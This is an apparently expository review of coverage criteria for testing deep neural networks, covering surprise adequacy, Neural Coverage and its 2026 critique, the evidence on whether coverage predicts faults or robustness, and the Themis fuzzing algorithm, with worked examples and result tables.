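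This criterion is stricter than neuron coverage and needs more tests. It also takes a lot of computation to check. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2023) left it out of its comparison because modern networks have too many neurons to make it practical.

A cheaper approach is to look only at the neurons that matter most. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, choose these with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the network's output score for an input and works backwards, dividing the score among the neurons of each layer in proportion to their contributions. For a neuron j, the relevance is

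R_j = Σ_k [ a_j w_jk / (Σ_i a_i w_ik + ε) ] × R_k

where a_j is the neuron's activation, w_jk is its weight to neuron k in the next layer, R_k is the relevance that k has already received, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

On the clean image, the toy network's output is 0.30. Neuron h₁ contributes 1 × 0.40 to it and h₂ contributes 2 × 0.20, so each receives half of the output, or 0.15. They are equally relevant, although h₁ has twice the activation. (The constant −0.5 is shared out in the same proportions.)

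Gerasimou and colleagues add up each neuron's relevance over the training set and select the m neurons with the highest totals. Their tool, DeepImportance, then groups each selected neuron's training activations into clusters, choosing the number of clusters automatically. Importance-driven coverage is the share of all combinations of clusters, one from each selected neuron, that the tests have reached. If one important neuron has three clusters and another has two, there are six combinations, and tests that reach three of them score 50%.

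The developer still sets m, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with it. Six neurons with three clusters each have 729 combinations, and ten have 59,049. Each test covers only one combination, so 10,000 tests could cover at most 17% of the 59,049.

Gerasimou and colleagues call the chosen neurons high-risk and argue that they deserve the most thorough testing. That seems sensible for common decisions, but a rare fault may depend on neurons that contribute little on ordinary training images and so would not be among the top m.

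### Distance from the training data

A count of covered neurons gives little information about any single input. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) instead score each input by its surprise, which is how far its activations are from those the network produced on its training data. They call an input's list of activations its activation trace, α(x), and define surprise in two ways.

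Likelihood-based surprise estimates how common similar traces were in training:

f(x) = average over the training inputs xᵢ of K(α(x) − α(xᵢ))

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when the two traces are identical, so f is high where training traces are crowded together. A density of 0.1 gives a surprise of 2.3, and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9.

Distance-based surprise is for classifiers only. It finds the nearest training trace that the network puts in the same class as the new input, and then the trace nearest to that one in any other class:

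DSA(x) = (distance from x to the nearest trace in its own class) / (distance from that trace to the nearest one in another class)

Suppose one class has a training trace at (0, 0) and another class has one at (4, 0). A new input that the network puts in the first class has a surprise of 1/4 if its trace is at (1, 0) and 3/4 if its trace is at (3, 0).

Kim and colleagues want high scores for inputs near the boundary between classes, and the second input fits that aim. But an input at (−3, 0) also scores 3/4, although it lies on the far side of its own class. The denominator doesn't depend on the new input's position, so the score can't distinguish an input that lies toward another class from one that lies away from it.

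To turn surprise into coverage, the developer sets an upper limit U and divides the range from 0 to U into n buckets. Coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one test. With U = 1 and n = 4, two tests with scores of 1/4 and 3/4 fill two of the four buckets, so coverage is 50%. The limit is necessary because surprise has no maximum. A traffic sign would have an extremely high surprise score for an animal classifier, but nobody needs to test the classifier on traffic signs.

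The developer also chooses the layer and, for the likelihood version, the width of the bell curve and the amount of variation below which the program ignores a neuron. All the traces for comparison come from the training data.

Kim and colleagues checked whether surprise can separate adversarial images from ordinary ones. They trained simple classifiers on the surprise scores of 1,000 images of each kind and tested them on another 9,000 of each. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation, the best results were 100% for MNIST and 94.53% for CIFAR-10. Surprise clearly responds to adversarial noise, but they didn't test in this experiment whether it responds as well to fog or rain.

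Vekariya and colleagues use a third version based on the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely each class is spread in each direction. If a class has standard deviations of 1 and 3 along two uncorrelated axes, an input 3 away from the class mean scores 9 if it lies along the first axis and 1 if it lies along the second.

*Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) presents a simpler measure that needs only the centre of each class, which is the average of its training traces. The measure takes the mean distance of each class's test inputs from its centre, then averages these means over all classes. For example, if one class has two tests at distances of 5 and 1, it scores 3, and if the only other class scores 1, the dispersion is 2. A value close to that of the training data suggests that the tests resemble the training data and leave other regions untested.

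Because dispersion is an average, it can fall when a tester adds tests. A third test exactly at the first centre would lower that class's dispersion from 3 to 2 and the total from 2 to 1.5, even though the suite still contains all the earlier tests.

Vekariya and colleagues' fuzzer avoids this problem because it doesn't use the average to decide what to keep. If a mutated image passes, the fuzzer keeps it when it is further from the centre of its true class than its parent was. For the surprise measures, the fuzzer compares the child's score with the parent's. The number of buckets therefore affects only the coverage the tool reports.

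However, this rule favours images ever further from the training data, and it has no upper limit like U. An unreadable image can also be far from its class centre, so only the limits on the mutations keep the search among valid images.

### Neural Coverage and the 2026 critique

Yuan and colleagues objected to the thresholds, sections and buckets in these criteria. They argued that a neuron's output is continuous and that neurons in a layer work together, so counting them one at a time misses much of what the layer does. They listed eight requirements for a coverage criterion, including that it should describe continuous outputs precisely, reflect correlations between neurons, update with little computation as new tests arrive, and require no settings. They designed Neural Coverage (NLC) to meet all eight.

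NLC measures how widely the activations in each layer vary, and how strongly they vary together. For a layer of m neurons it is

NLC of a layer = (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

where cov is the covariance of two neurons' activations over the tests, and the covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. If two neurons each have a variance of 4 and their covariance is 1, the layer scores (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5. The network's total is the sum over its layers. The developer sets nothing, and can choose to start from covariances measured on the training data.

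In January 2026, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argued in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC does not qualify as a coverage criterion. Two of the five, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had devised surprise adequacy, which Yuan and colleagues had rated below NLC. That is a reason to check the critique carefully, but its main argument is simple arithmetic.

Suppose a layer has one neuron, and two tests give it activations of +10 and −10. The variance of the activations is 100. If the tester adds two tests that give activations of +5 and −5, the variance drops to 62.5. A coverage measure should be monotonic, meaning that it never falls when tests are added, because the earlier tests still reach the same states.

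Yuan and colleagues knew about this and made the program update NLC only when the value increases, so the result depends on the order of the tests. If the pair at ±10 comes first, NLC is 100 and the pair at ±5 leaves it unchanged. If the pair at ±5 comes first, NLC is 25 and the second pair raises it to 62.5, which is 37.5% lower than the result for the same four tests in the other order.

Kim and colleagues tested how much the order of the test images affects NLC by measuring it on three image classifiers and shuffling the images 20 times for each. Across the shuffles, the lowest value was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. A difference of 10% could easily reverse a comparison between two similar test sets.

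Dependence on test order is less of a problem for fuzzing. TensorFuzz's novelty test also depends on order, and Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could still be useful for guiding a search. A more serious problem is that variance measures spread but ignores gaps. After tests with activations of +10 and −10, an input with an activation of 0 is far from both, but it would lower the variance to about 67, so the fuzzer would have no basis for keeping it. With k-multisection coverage, the same input would normally reach a new section.

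NLC also has no maximum, so a developer can't use it to work out what share of the testing is done. Yuan and colleagues suggest treating a value that has stopped rising as a sign that the tests have explored nearly everything, but a plateau might equally mean that the mutations can't reach anything more extreme.

Kim and colleagues also found that the last layer supplied over 89% of the total NLC score in every network they tested, so a measure meant to cover all the layers mostly reflects the last one. This can easily happen when layers differ in scale, because doubling every activation in a layer quadruples its score. They recommend reporting each layer's score separately.

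The sum can also be the same when neurons vary together in different ways. Kim and colleagues give two covariance matrices for three neurons, each with a variance of 4. In one, the first and second neurons have a covariance of 1, as do the second and third. In the other, only the first and third are correlated, with a covariance of 2. NLC gives both matrices the same score.

Kim and colleagues propose using the determinant of the matrix, which measures the volume that the activations spread over. It separates the two cases, with values of 56 and 48, but it is zero if any neuron in the layer never varies, as with h₁ in the rain. It is also zero whenever a layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests, which would be common early in a fuzzing run. They acknowledge that the determinant takes a lot of computation and would not fix NLC's other faults.

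### Can researchers rank test sets in advance?

The critique also covers the evidence for NLC. Nobody knows the true coverage of a test set, so Yuan and colleagues built three sets that they thought they could rank and checked which criteria gave the same ranking. One set was the original test data. The other two contained slightly noisy copies of only 100 test images, and one was as large as the original while the other was ten times as large. They ranked the original first, the larger set of copies second and the smaller one last.

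The text experiment used 100 film reviews with their words shuffled, instead of added noise. NLC gave the three sets scores of 1,280, 133 and 11, in the expected order. Of 26 settings of ten earlier criteria, only distance-based surprise with buckets 0.1 wide also produced that order, with much closer scores of 25, 24 and 18.

Kim and colleagues reply that noisy copies may look alike to a person even though the network processes them differently. They compared the average distribution of activations in sets of such copies with that of the full CIFAR-10 test set. Sets made from 100 random images were very close to it, while sets made from 100 similar images were almost 200 times as far away. So the choice of the 100 images matters a great deal, and a fixed ranking ignores it. Still, two sets can have the same average distribution even when one contains far fewer kinds of image, so the closeness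 of the random sets doesn't show that the copies were as diverse as the originals.

Yuan and colleagues also ranked test sets by how well they reveal faults. They added adversarial noise to 1,000 test images in a way that left the network's predictions unchanged, and ranked this set below the full test set. Only the NLC criterion produced the same order.

To challenge that ranking, Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty versions of a network, with defects that imitate developers' mistakes, and counted how many each test set exposed. The ordinary test set exposed 44 and the perturbed one 46. The researchers explain that the noise pushes images towards a decision boundary, where a small defect is more likely to change the network's answer.

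A gap of two is small, and they seem to have perturbed the whole test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues used a tenth of it. If so, their experiment removes one of the main reasons for the original ranking. It does show that images can be useful tests even if the current network gets them right. Kim and colleagues suggest building each test set by adding tests to the previous one, which makes ranking them safer. The larger set then covers at least as much as the smaller one, however coverage is defined.

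### What developers set by hand

| Criterion | Set by the developer | Taken from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Threshold t | Nothing |
| k-multisection | Number of sections k | Each neuron's range |
| Boundary, strong activation | Any extra margin | Each neuron's range |
| Top-k | Number of top neurons k | Nothing |
| Surprise | Layer, limit U, number of buckets n, and filter and bell width for the likelihood version | Activation traces |
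| Importance-driven | Number of neurons m | Important neurons and their clusters |
| Class dispersion | Layer | Class centres |
| NLC | Nothing | Starting covariances, if wanted |

Huang and colleagues justify Themis by claiming that DeepXplore, DeepGauge, DeepImportance and surprise adequacy all require developers to specify by hand the activation values that are likely to cause faults. None of the four original papers describes anything like that.

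Huang and colleagues describe a criterion that covers values on both sides of a threshold. DeepXplore's neuron coverage comes closest to it, because the developer chooses the threshold, but it counts only values above that threshold. Every neuron can also share the same threshold, which determines when a neuron counts as activated. DeepXplore finds wrong outputs separately, by comparing several networks.

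In one account of DeepGauge, the user divides each neuron's values into segments, with narrower segments near zero. Ma and colleagues, who introduced DeepGauge, instead take the range of each neuron's values on the training data and divide it into equal sections.

Huang and colleagues say that developers using DeepImportance specify fault-inducing values for the important neurons. But in Gerasimou and colleagues' paper, the program finds both the neurons and the clusters by analysing the training set.

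Huang and colleagues' description of surprise adequacy differs most from the original. They say that developers specify fault-inducing values in the softmax layer, which turns logits into probabilities. Kim, Feldt and Yoo leave the choice of layer open and make it one of their research questions. They also state that surprise, unlike branch coverage, has no finite set of targets.

A developer can choose a threshold such as k = 8 without knowing where the faults are. Naming the fault in the toy network, however, would require knowing that the car turns the wrong way once rain pushes h₂ below 0.05, and a developer who already knew that would have little need for a fuzzer.

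The claim is true in a weaker form, since the developer has to choose these settings without knowing which will help. With k = 4 instead of 8, the toy fuzzer misses the fault. Yuan and colleagues found that coverage results are usually very sensitive to such settings and that the papers give hardly any guidance on choosing them. Gerasimou and colleagues had made a similar complaint about DeepGauge in 2020. NLC removed the settings in 2023, a year before Themis, but Huang and colleagues do not include it among the four methods they compare with Themis.

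## Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Researchers rely in three ways on the assumption that tests with higher coverage expose more faults. They rate test sets by coverage, have fuzzers keep inputs that raise it, and retrain networks on high-coverage tests to try to make them more robust. Coverage could work for one of these purposes and fail for another. For example, Kim and colleagues criticize the evidence that NLC can rank test sets, but say the separate experiment on guiding mutation with NLC was properly designed.

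### Why the early results looked good

In the *DeepGauge* experiments, Ma and colleagues increased coverage by adding adversarial images to a test set, but this also doubled the set's size. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) added the missing control for size, using a CIFAR-10 classifier. The initial 5,000 test images covered 58.53% of the sections in k-multisection coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 ordinary test images instead raised it to 64.50%, so the adversarial images had no advantage in increasing coverage.

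Tools such as DeepXplore and DLFuzz use gradients to search for wrong answers and new neuron activity at the same time. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argue that the early successes probably came from the search for wrong answers. In their preliminary experiments, adversarial examples were spread throughout the space that coverage criteria divide into states, while natural images were very sparse in it. If so, a search for adversarial examples will find them whether or not it also tries to raise coverage.

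DeepXplore's own results fit this explanation, since it found fewer disagreements with its neuron term turned on.

### Raising coverage on purpose

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues deliberately raised neuron coverage and measured what happened to the tests. They started from two standard attacks, Carlini-Wagner and projected gradient descent, which look for a small change δ that makes the network misread an image x. They then added a term that rewards spreading activity across the neurons. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the search minimises

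c × L(x + δ) + ‖δ‖ + λ × Σ D(a(x + δ), U)

L is low when the network gives a wrong answer, c sets the weight given to L, and ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel. The sum runs over the targeted layers. D measures how far a layer's activations, a, are from a uniform distribution, U, in which every neuron is equally active. The weight λ ranged from 0, which gives the ordinary attack, to 100,000.

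The researchers attacked eight networks: four that read handwritten digits, two that classify CIFAR-10 photographs and two that steer a car. By varying λ, the targeted layers and the attack settings, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. For each network and attack, they measured neuron coverage at four thresholds and correlated it with the share of images the network got wrong. This gave 64 results (8 networks × 2 attacks × 4 thresholds). They also checked whether the images still looked natural and whether the network's answers were spread evenly over the classes.

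| Property of the tests | Strong positive link with coverage | Negative link |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The researchers measured naturalness with two automatic scores for generated images, but did not apply them to the digits. The answers became unevenly spread across classes because raising coverage tends to push images towards the classes that activate more neurons.

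Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude from the 33 negative results that raising neuron coverage is likely to harm defect detection. Their individual correlations suggest that neuron coverage is an erratic guide to faults, but not a consistently harmful one. Most of the correlations are weak, and among those larger than 0.3 in magnitude, ten are negative and eight are positive. For one CIFAR-10 network, five of the eight results were between 0.5 and 0.6.

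The experiment's design also requires the search to pursue coverage and attack success at the same time. The average success rate fell from 65% at λ = 0 to 35% at λ = 100,000, which is unsurprising, because having to even out the activations leaves fewer ways to make the network fail. A fuzzer that mutates images at random and keeps those that raise coverage does not have this constraint. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against maximising coverage than against using it to decide which images to keep.

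Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly limit their claim to a lack of correlation and say nothing about causation. They warn against making neuron coverage the objective when generating tests, but do not call it useless.

### Coverage and robustness

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared networks instead of test sets. They trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and retrained each one three times, using adversarial images from a different attack each time, for a total of 100 networks. They ran the original test set through each network, measured eight kinds of coverage, and compared them with two measures of robustness, the CLEVER score and the Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score estimates how far an input must move before the network's answer can change. The Lipschitz constant limits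 how much the output can change for a given change in the input.

Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive result was a weak one for strong neuron activation coverage on CIFAR-10.

All the networks for a dataset were tested on the same images, so the differences in coverage came from the networks. The result means that a high coverage score doesn't indicate a robust network. The result doesn't show whether a test set with higher coverage would find more faults in a single network.

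Dong and colleagues also checked whether networks became more robust when retrained on adversarial images that had raised coverage more. They found no positive correlation. They suggest that this is because retraining can produce a very different network, whereas a programmer can fix a bug without changing the rest of the program.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated and extended earlier work on this question. It added EuroSAT, a dataset with larger images, and an attack that needs less computation. It also alternated between generating tests and retraining, as a developer might. The quality of the networks did not rise steadily with coverage.

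The most practical test of retraining comes from Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* They altered photographs of crowds and collected those on which a person detector did much worse than on the originals. In some runs they kept every such image, and in others only those that also produced higher coverage than the original. They tried three coverage criteria, using both adversarial changes and everyday ones such as brightness and contrast. Retraining on the collected images improved the detector's score by 26% to 64% on average, depending on the kind of robustness. They found no benefit from requiring higher coverage.

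### Test sets of equal size

Chen and colleagues tested whether coverage predicts errors when every test set has the same number of inputs. They used nine pairings of a dataset and a network, covering photographs, digits, driving and speech. For each pairing and attack, they built 500 test sets by mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They then correlated coverage with the share of adversarial inputs and with the share of inputs that the network got wrong. The experiments ran for more than six months.

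The criteria that count neurons or sections were mostly poor predictors of the share of adversarial inputs. For k-multisection coverage, only 3% of the correlations with that share were moderate or stronger, and 45% were negative. Strong neuron activation coverage did best in this group, with 17% of its correlations moderate or stronger. Likelihood-based surprise coverage did better, with at least a moderate positive correlation for five of the nine pairings.

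Results for a single network could depend heavily on how the researchers altered the images. The table gives the correlations with the share of altered images in 1,000-image test sets for a DAVE steering network.

| Change to the images | Neuron coverage | Strong activation | Likelihood surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking parts of the view | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Changing the lighting | −0.86 | −0.65 | 0.96 |

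A developer who used neuron coverage to compare test sets with different lighting would tend to pick the one with fewer altered images. Surprise coverage does very well in both cases, but this depends on its upper limit U, which developers have no clear rule for choosing. Chen and colleagues first set U to the highest score in the test data. When they lowered it to exclude the top tenth of scores, most of the correlations they rechecked turned negative. On one CIFAR-10 network, the correlation fell from 0.71 to −0.86. This is probably because many adversarial images scored above the new limit and no longer filled any bucket.

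In their review, Guo and colleagues also conclude that surprise coverage correlates with error detection and that criteria based on neuron outputs do not. The FuzzInsight results of Vekariya and colleagues are less encouraging for surprise coverage. Their traffic-sign network classified 99.69% of the original test images correctly, and this test set reached 84.7% distance-based surprise coverage. Seven sets of fuzzed images that the network misclassified reached only 45% to 61%. The sets may differ in size and variety, but coverage was so much lower for the misclassified images that it can't serve as a simple measure of how many faults a test set contains.

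### Why natural and adversarial inputs give different answers

The positive results came almost entirely from test sets that contained adversarial inputs. When Chen and colleagues used only natural inputs, about 74% of the correlations between coverage and the error rate were not significant, and none reached moderate strength. Pavlitskaya and colleagues report that Li and colleagues had also found no correlation between the coverage of natural test sets and the number of misclassified inputs in them.

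One reason is that random sets of natural images all have nearly the same error rate. In the mixed sets, the share of adversarial inputs could be anything from none to all, so there was a large difference for coverage to reflect. Chen and colleagues point out that natural errors are rare for many networks, but the problem remains even when errors are common. One of their ImageNet classifiers got 35% of its test images wrong, yet random sets of 1,000 of those images will usually have error rates between 32% and 38%. A real link between coverage and errors could easily go unnoticed over such a narrow range, so these results are weaker evidence against coverage than they first appear.

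Adversarial images also differ from natural ones in ways that are unrelated to misclassification. One of the attacks, the fast gradient sign method, doesn't minimize its changes to an image, and it often pushes activations outside their training range. On one CIFAR-10 network, strong neuron activation coverage had a correlation of 0.72 with the share of images from this attack. The correlation was between 0.06 and 0.14 for three attacks designed to make smaller changes. Coverage may depend more on the size of the change than on whether the network misclassifies the image.

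When a network makes a mistake on a natural input, such as an ordinary photograph, its neurons often all stay within their usual ranges. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) adds that a natural test set with high neuron coverage may share the biases of the training set. If neither set contains foggy roads, the tests can exercise everything the network has learned and still miss its problem with fog.

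Comparing natural images with adversarial ones cannot show whether a difference in coverage comes from altering the image or from the model misclassifying it. Separating the two effects requires a third group of images, altered in a similar way but still classified correctly.

### Language models and the missing control

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) included this third group in a study of transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Their main results cover BERT, T5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, which are older and fairly small models. For the classification tasks, such as recognising the topic of a news story, they took 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. They altered these texts to make one set that kept the model's answers the same and another that changed them. In one question, misspelling "How" as "Htow" did not change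 the answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" did.

The harmless and harmful changes raised coverage by almost the same amount. For models of Llama-2's type, strong neuron activation coverage rose by 21.8 percentage points with the harmless changes and by 22.6 with the harmful ones. The gap was clearer for neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75, which rose by 1.9 and 4.1 points respectively. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but Ren and colleagues reported an average difference of only 0.32%. Nearly all the extra coverage came from adding new text, whether or not the model got it wrong.

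Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with sets made from slightly altered copies of a few of them, and coverage ranked the original texts higher, as expected, in 26 of 33 classification cases. In another test, it ranked sets with two classes above sets with one in 30 of 33 cases. Kim and colleagues' objection to ranking test sets in advance applies to the first test, because altered copies can vary more inside a network than they appear to. Still, a developer who can label only a few thousand texts could reasonably use coverage to avoid picking near-duplicates.

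*Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) also gives coverage some support. The study used metamorphic relations, which allow testing without known correct answers. Some coverage measures correlated usefully with how comprehensive a test set was, but the same measures were not robust in a separate stability analysis.

Ren and colleagues then tried using coverage to guide fuzzing. They started with 1,000 texts, changed them by replacing words with synonyms, altering tenses and repeating words, and stopped after generating 10,000 new texts.

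| Rule for keeping inputs | Failures in 10,000 texts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No coverage guidance | 1,589 | not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 s |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 s |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 s |
| Any of the three | 2,045 | 265 s |

The 15 extra failures from neuron coverage could easily be due to chance. The other improvements look real, and the combined rule found 29% more failures than unguided mutation.

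Coverage may not be the cause, though. The guided fuzzer returns successful mutations to the queue and mutates them again, so its texts can accumulate several edits. The unguided version seems to have mutated only the original texts. The combined rule keeps a text if any one of three measures rises, so it probably keeps the most texts and accumulates the most edits. More edits make the model more likely to fail, but they also make the text more likely to have changed meaning. Comparing the guided fuzzer with one that kept the same number of texts at random would show how much of the 29% is due to coverage.

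The same doubt applies to some of the best evidence for coverage guidance. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, DeepHunter found over five times as many errors as unguided random testing, but it also kept partly changed images to change further in another round. Keeping such images is useful in itself, as the rainy road example showed, and a fuzzer can do it without measuring coverage.

Ren and colleagues also fuzzed models that translate and summarise. They scored the outputs with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference text. BLEU fell by 7.11% without coverage guidance and by 10.65% with all three criteria. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a factual error, because a correct translation can use different words. Ren and colleagues suggest that coverage guidance could help expose factual inconsistencies in generated text, but their experiments did not test this.

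### What a fair comparison needs

Every version of a fuzzer in a comparison should start from the same seeds and use the same mutations, limits and oracle. Researchers should compare finished test sets of equal size, because most coverage measures rise as a test set grows. When they compare fuzzers, they should also give each one the same running time, because measuring coverage takes time that the fuzzer could spend on more inputs.

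A guided fuzzer can have a higher failure rate per input than an unguided one but find fewer failures in the same time because it tries fewer inputs. Suppose an unguided fuzzer tries 100 inputs a second and 2% of them fail, while a guided one tries 20 a second and 4% fail. In one minute, the unguided fuzzer finds 120 failures and the guided one finds 48.

Ren and colleagues' results could change in this way. At its original failure rate, unguided mutation would need about 12,900 texts to match the combined rule's 2,045 failures. The combined rule is therefore worth using only if it adds less than 29% to the time each text takes, which can't be checked without a time for unguided mutation. If the times in the table are for whole runs, neuron coverage alone found about 16 failures a second and the combined rule about 8.

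A fair test also needs two unguided baselines, one that mutates only the original seeds and one that randomly keeps intermediate inputs at the same rate as the guided fuzzer. Researchers should repeat each run several times because mutation is random.

FuzzInsight, the most thorough recent comparison of criteria, meets some of these conditions. Vekariya and colleagues gave all seven criteria the same mutations and number of iterations. The table shows running times for five of the criteria, averaged over the four datasets.

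| Criterion guiding the fuzzer | Average running time |
|---|---|
| Latent space class dispersion | 128 minutes |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 148 minutes |
| Mahalanobis surprise | 152 minutes |
| Neuron coverage | 18.6 hours |
| k-multisection coverage | 52.5 hours |

The slowest criterion took almost 25 times as long as the fastest. With k-multisection coverage, the fuzzer tracked 1,500 sections for every neuron, and one run on CIFAR-100 took six and a half days. Class dispersion needs only one distance per input.

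The extra time made little difference. The failures found with each criterion usually reached similar levels on the other coverage measures, typically within 5% of the best. The slow criteria did not always raise their own scores the most. On CIFAR-100, for example, failures found with k-multisection guidance reached 75.83% of the sections, while those found with class dispersion reached 79.83%. The gains from retraining also differed little between criteria.

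All 84 set-ups in FuzzInsight used some form of coverage, so it can show that one criterion is faster than another, but not that any of them is better than no coverage guidance. Since seven such different criteria performed nearly the same, the mutations and the choice of seeds may largely determine the result. A developer could first run the fuzzer without coverage guidance for the same two hours. One who still wants guidance has little reason to use the slow criteria.

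## How Themis searches without preset activation targets

The coverage criteria described so far score the activations that an altered input produces. Themis scores how far those activations have moved from the ones the clean input produced. Huang and colleagues presented it in 2024 at ISSRE, a conference on software reliability. (An unrelated tool that tests software for unfair discrimination has the same name.)

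Themis is based on the idea that slight noise in an image should change a network's internal activations very little, so if they change a lot, the output has probably changed too. Each neuron's activation on the clean image serves as its reference value, so the developer doesn't have to specify which activations to look for.

### Measuring sensitivity

Huang and colleagues define the sensitivity of a network to noise of strength θ on an image I as

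S(θ) = Σᵢ |Nᵢ(I + E(θ)) − Nᵢ(I)|

where Nᵢ is the activation of neuron i and the sum runs over all the neurons. In the toy steering network, counting the output z as a neuron, rain has this effect:

| Rain θ | Change in h₁ | Change in h₂ | Change in z | Sensitivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | left |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 | right |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | right |

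Because the formula uses absolute values, it registers the fall in h₂ that neuron coverage missed.

But high sensitivity doesn't guarantee a fault. If both halves of the road image get brighter by 0.10, h₂ rises from 0.20 to 0.40 and z from 0.30 to 0.70. The sensitivity is again 0.60, but the car still steers left, with a wider margin than before. Huang and colleagues overstate the effect in one place, where they write that sensitive activations "inevitably" change the output. Elsewhere they correctly say only that sensitive activations are likely to change it.

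An earlier method, NSS, provides some direct evidence for the idea. In *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*, Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023) used the same sum to decide which unlabelled images people should label first. NSS makes one mild change to each image, such as a small rotation, and picks the images whose activations change most. It picked 5% of a pool of altered handwritten digits, and the network had misclassified 81.8% of those, compared with 21.3% for a random choice and 61.8% for DeepGini, the best of the other methods, which uses only the output probabilities. On house numbers with the LeNet-5 network, however, DeepGini was slightly ahead, at 53.2% against 52.7%.

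The pool mixed seven kinds of alteration, so NSS might have just picked the most badly damaged images. To check this, the researchers altered every image in a CIFAR-10 pool in the same way and by the same amount. With higher contrast, the network misclassified 48.4% of the images NSS picked, against 17.1% of a random selection. With rotation, the figures were 44.8% and 29.4%. Sensitivity therefore seems to identify images that a network tends to misclassify. These experiments didn't test whether it also helps decide how to change the noise on a given image, which is what Themis uses it for.

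### The algorithm

Themis repeats three phases. The pseudocode below follows Huang and colleagues' algorithm, with the bookkeeping for θ written out:

```
D ← an empty list for every neuron
faults ← empty list
for each clean input I:
    θ[I] ← random value within the allowed range

repeat:
    # Phase 1: measure
    for each clean input I:
        run the network on I and on I + E(θ[I])
        for each neuron i:
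            add |N_i(I + E(θ[I])) − N_i(I)| to D[i]
        if the two outputs differ:
            add (I, θ[I]) to faults

    # Phase 2: estimate coverage
    K ← k neurons sampled by the variance of D[i]
    for each neuron i in K:
        fit a normal distribution to D[i] by MCMC
    U ← neurons in K whose standard error is above t
    coverage ← 1 − (size of U / size of K)
    if coverage ≥ c: return faults

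    # Phase 3: search
    for each clean input I:
        change θ[I] to raise the sensitivity of the neurons in U
```

By default, k is 1,000 and t is 0.0.

Sensitivity affects the search only from the second round onwards, so the first pass through Phase 1 is ordinary random testing. If the developer allows rain up to 0.10 in the toy example, a random θ has a one in four chance of exceeding 0.075 and causing the fault. The activations of the clean images never change, so a program can compute them once and store them.

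### Fitting a distribution to each neuron

After Phase 1, Themis has a list of differences for each neuron, with one difference for every image in every round so far. Phase 2 fits each list to a normal distribution, or bell curve, that has mean μ and standard deviation σ.

Themis estimates these with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a way of exploring which values fit the data by taking a random walk among them. In the simplest version, each step proposes a value near the current one. If the new value fits the data better, the walk moves there. If it fits worse, the walk moves there with a probability equal to the ratio of the two fits:

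probability of moving = min(1, p(new) / p(current))

Suppose a neuron's differences are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, σ is fixed at 0.02, and every μ was equally likely beforehand. The walk is at μ = 0.12 and proposes 0.13. The sum of squared distances from the data would rise from 0.0008 to 0.0011, so the ratio is e^(−0.0003 / (2 × 0.02²)) ≈ 0.69. The walk moves to 0.13 with 69% probability and otherwise stays at 0.12 for that step. If it is at 0.13 and proposes 0.12, it always moves. Over many steps, the walk spends most of its time near values of μ that fit the data well.

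Because the walk is finite, its average for μ is slightly uncertain. The Monte Carlo standard error, or MCSE, estimates this uncertainty:

MCSE ≈ s / √n

where s is the spread of the μ values that the walk visited, and n is the number of effectively independent steps. In the example s is about 0.0115, so 1,000 such steps give an error of about 0.0004.

Themis treats a neuron as converged when its MCSE is 0.0. Any walk that moves has an error above zero, so the test must rely on rounding. If the software reports three decimal places, an MCSE below 0.0005 rounds to zero. Coverage is the share of neurons that have converged. In Huang and colleagues' illustration, six of twelve neurons have converged, so coverage is 50%.

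The rounding makes it possible to estimate how many tests a neuron needs. With m differences in its list, s is about σ/√m. If n is 1,000 and the cut-off is 0.0005, the neuron converges once m exceeds 4,000σ². A neuron whose differences have a standard deviation of 0.1 needs about 40 tests, and one with a standard deviation of 1 needs about 4,000. Themis therefore tests for longer when neurons' responses to the noise vary more, as Huang and colleagues intend.

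A drawback of the same formula is that coverage can rise without any new tests. If the developer makes the walk ten times longer, the second neuron needs only 400 tests.

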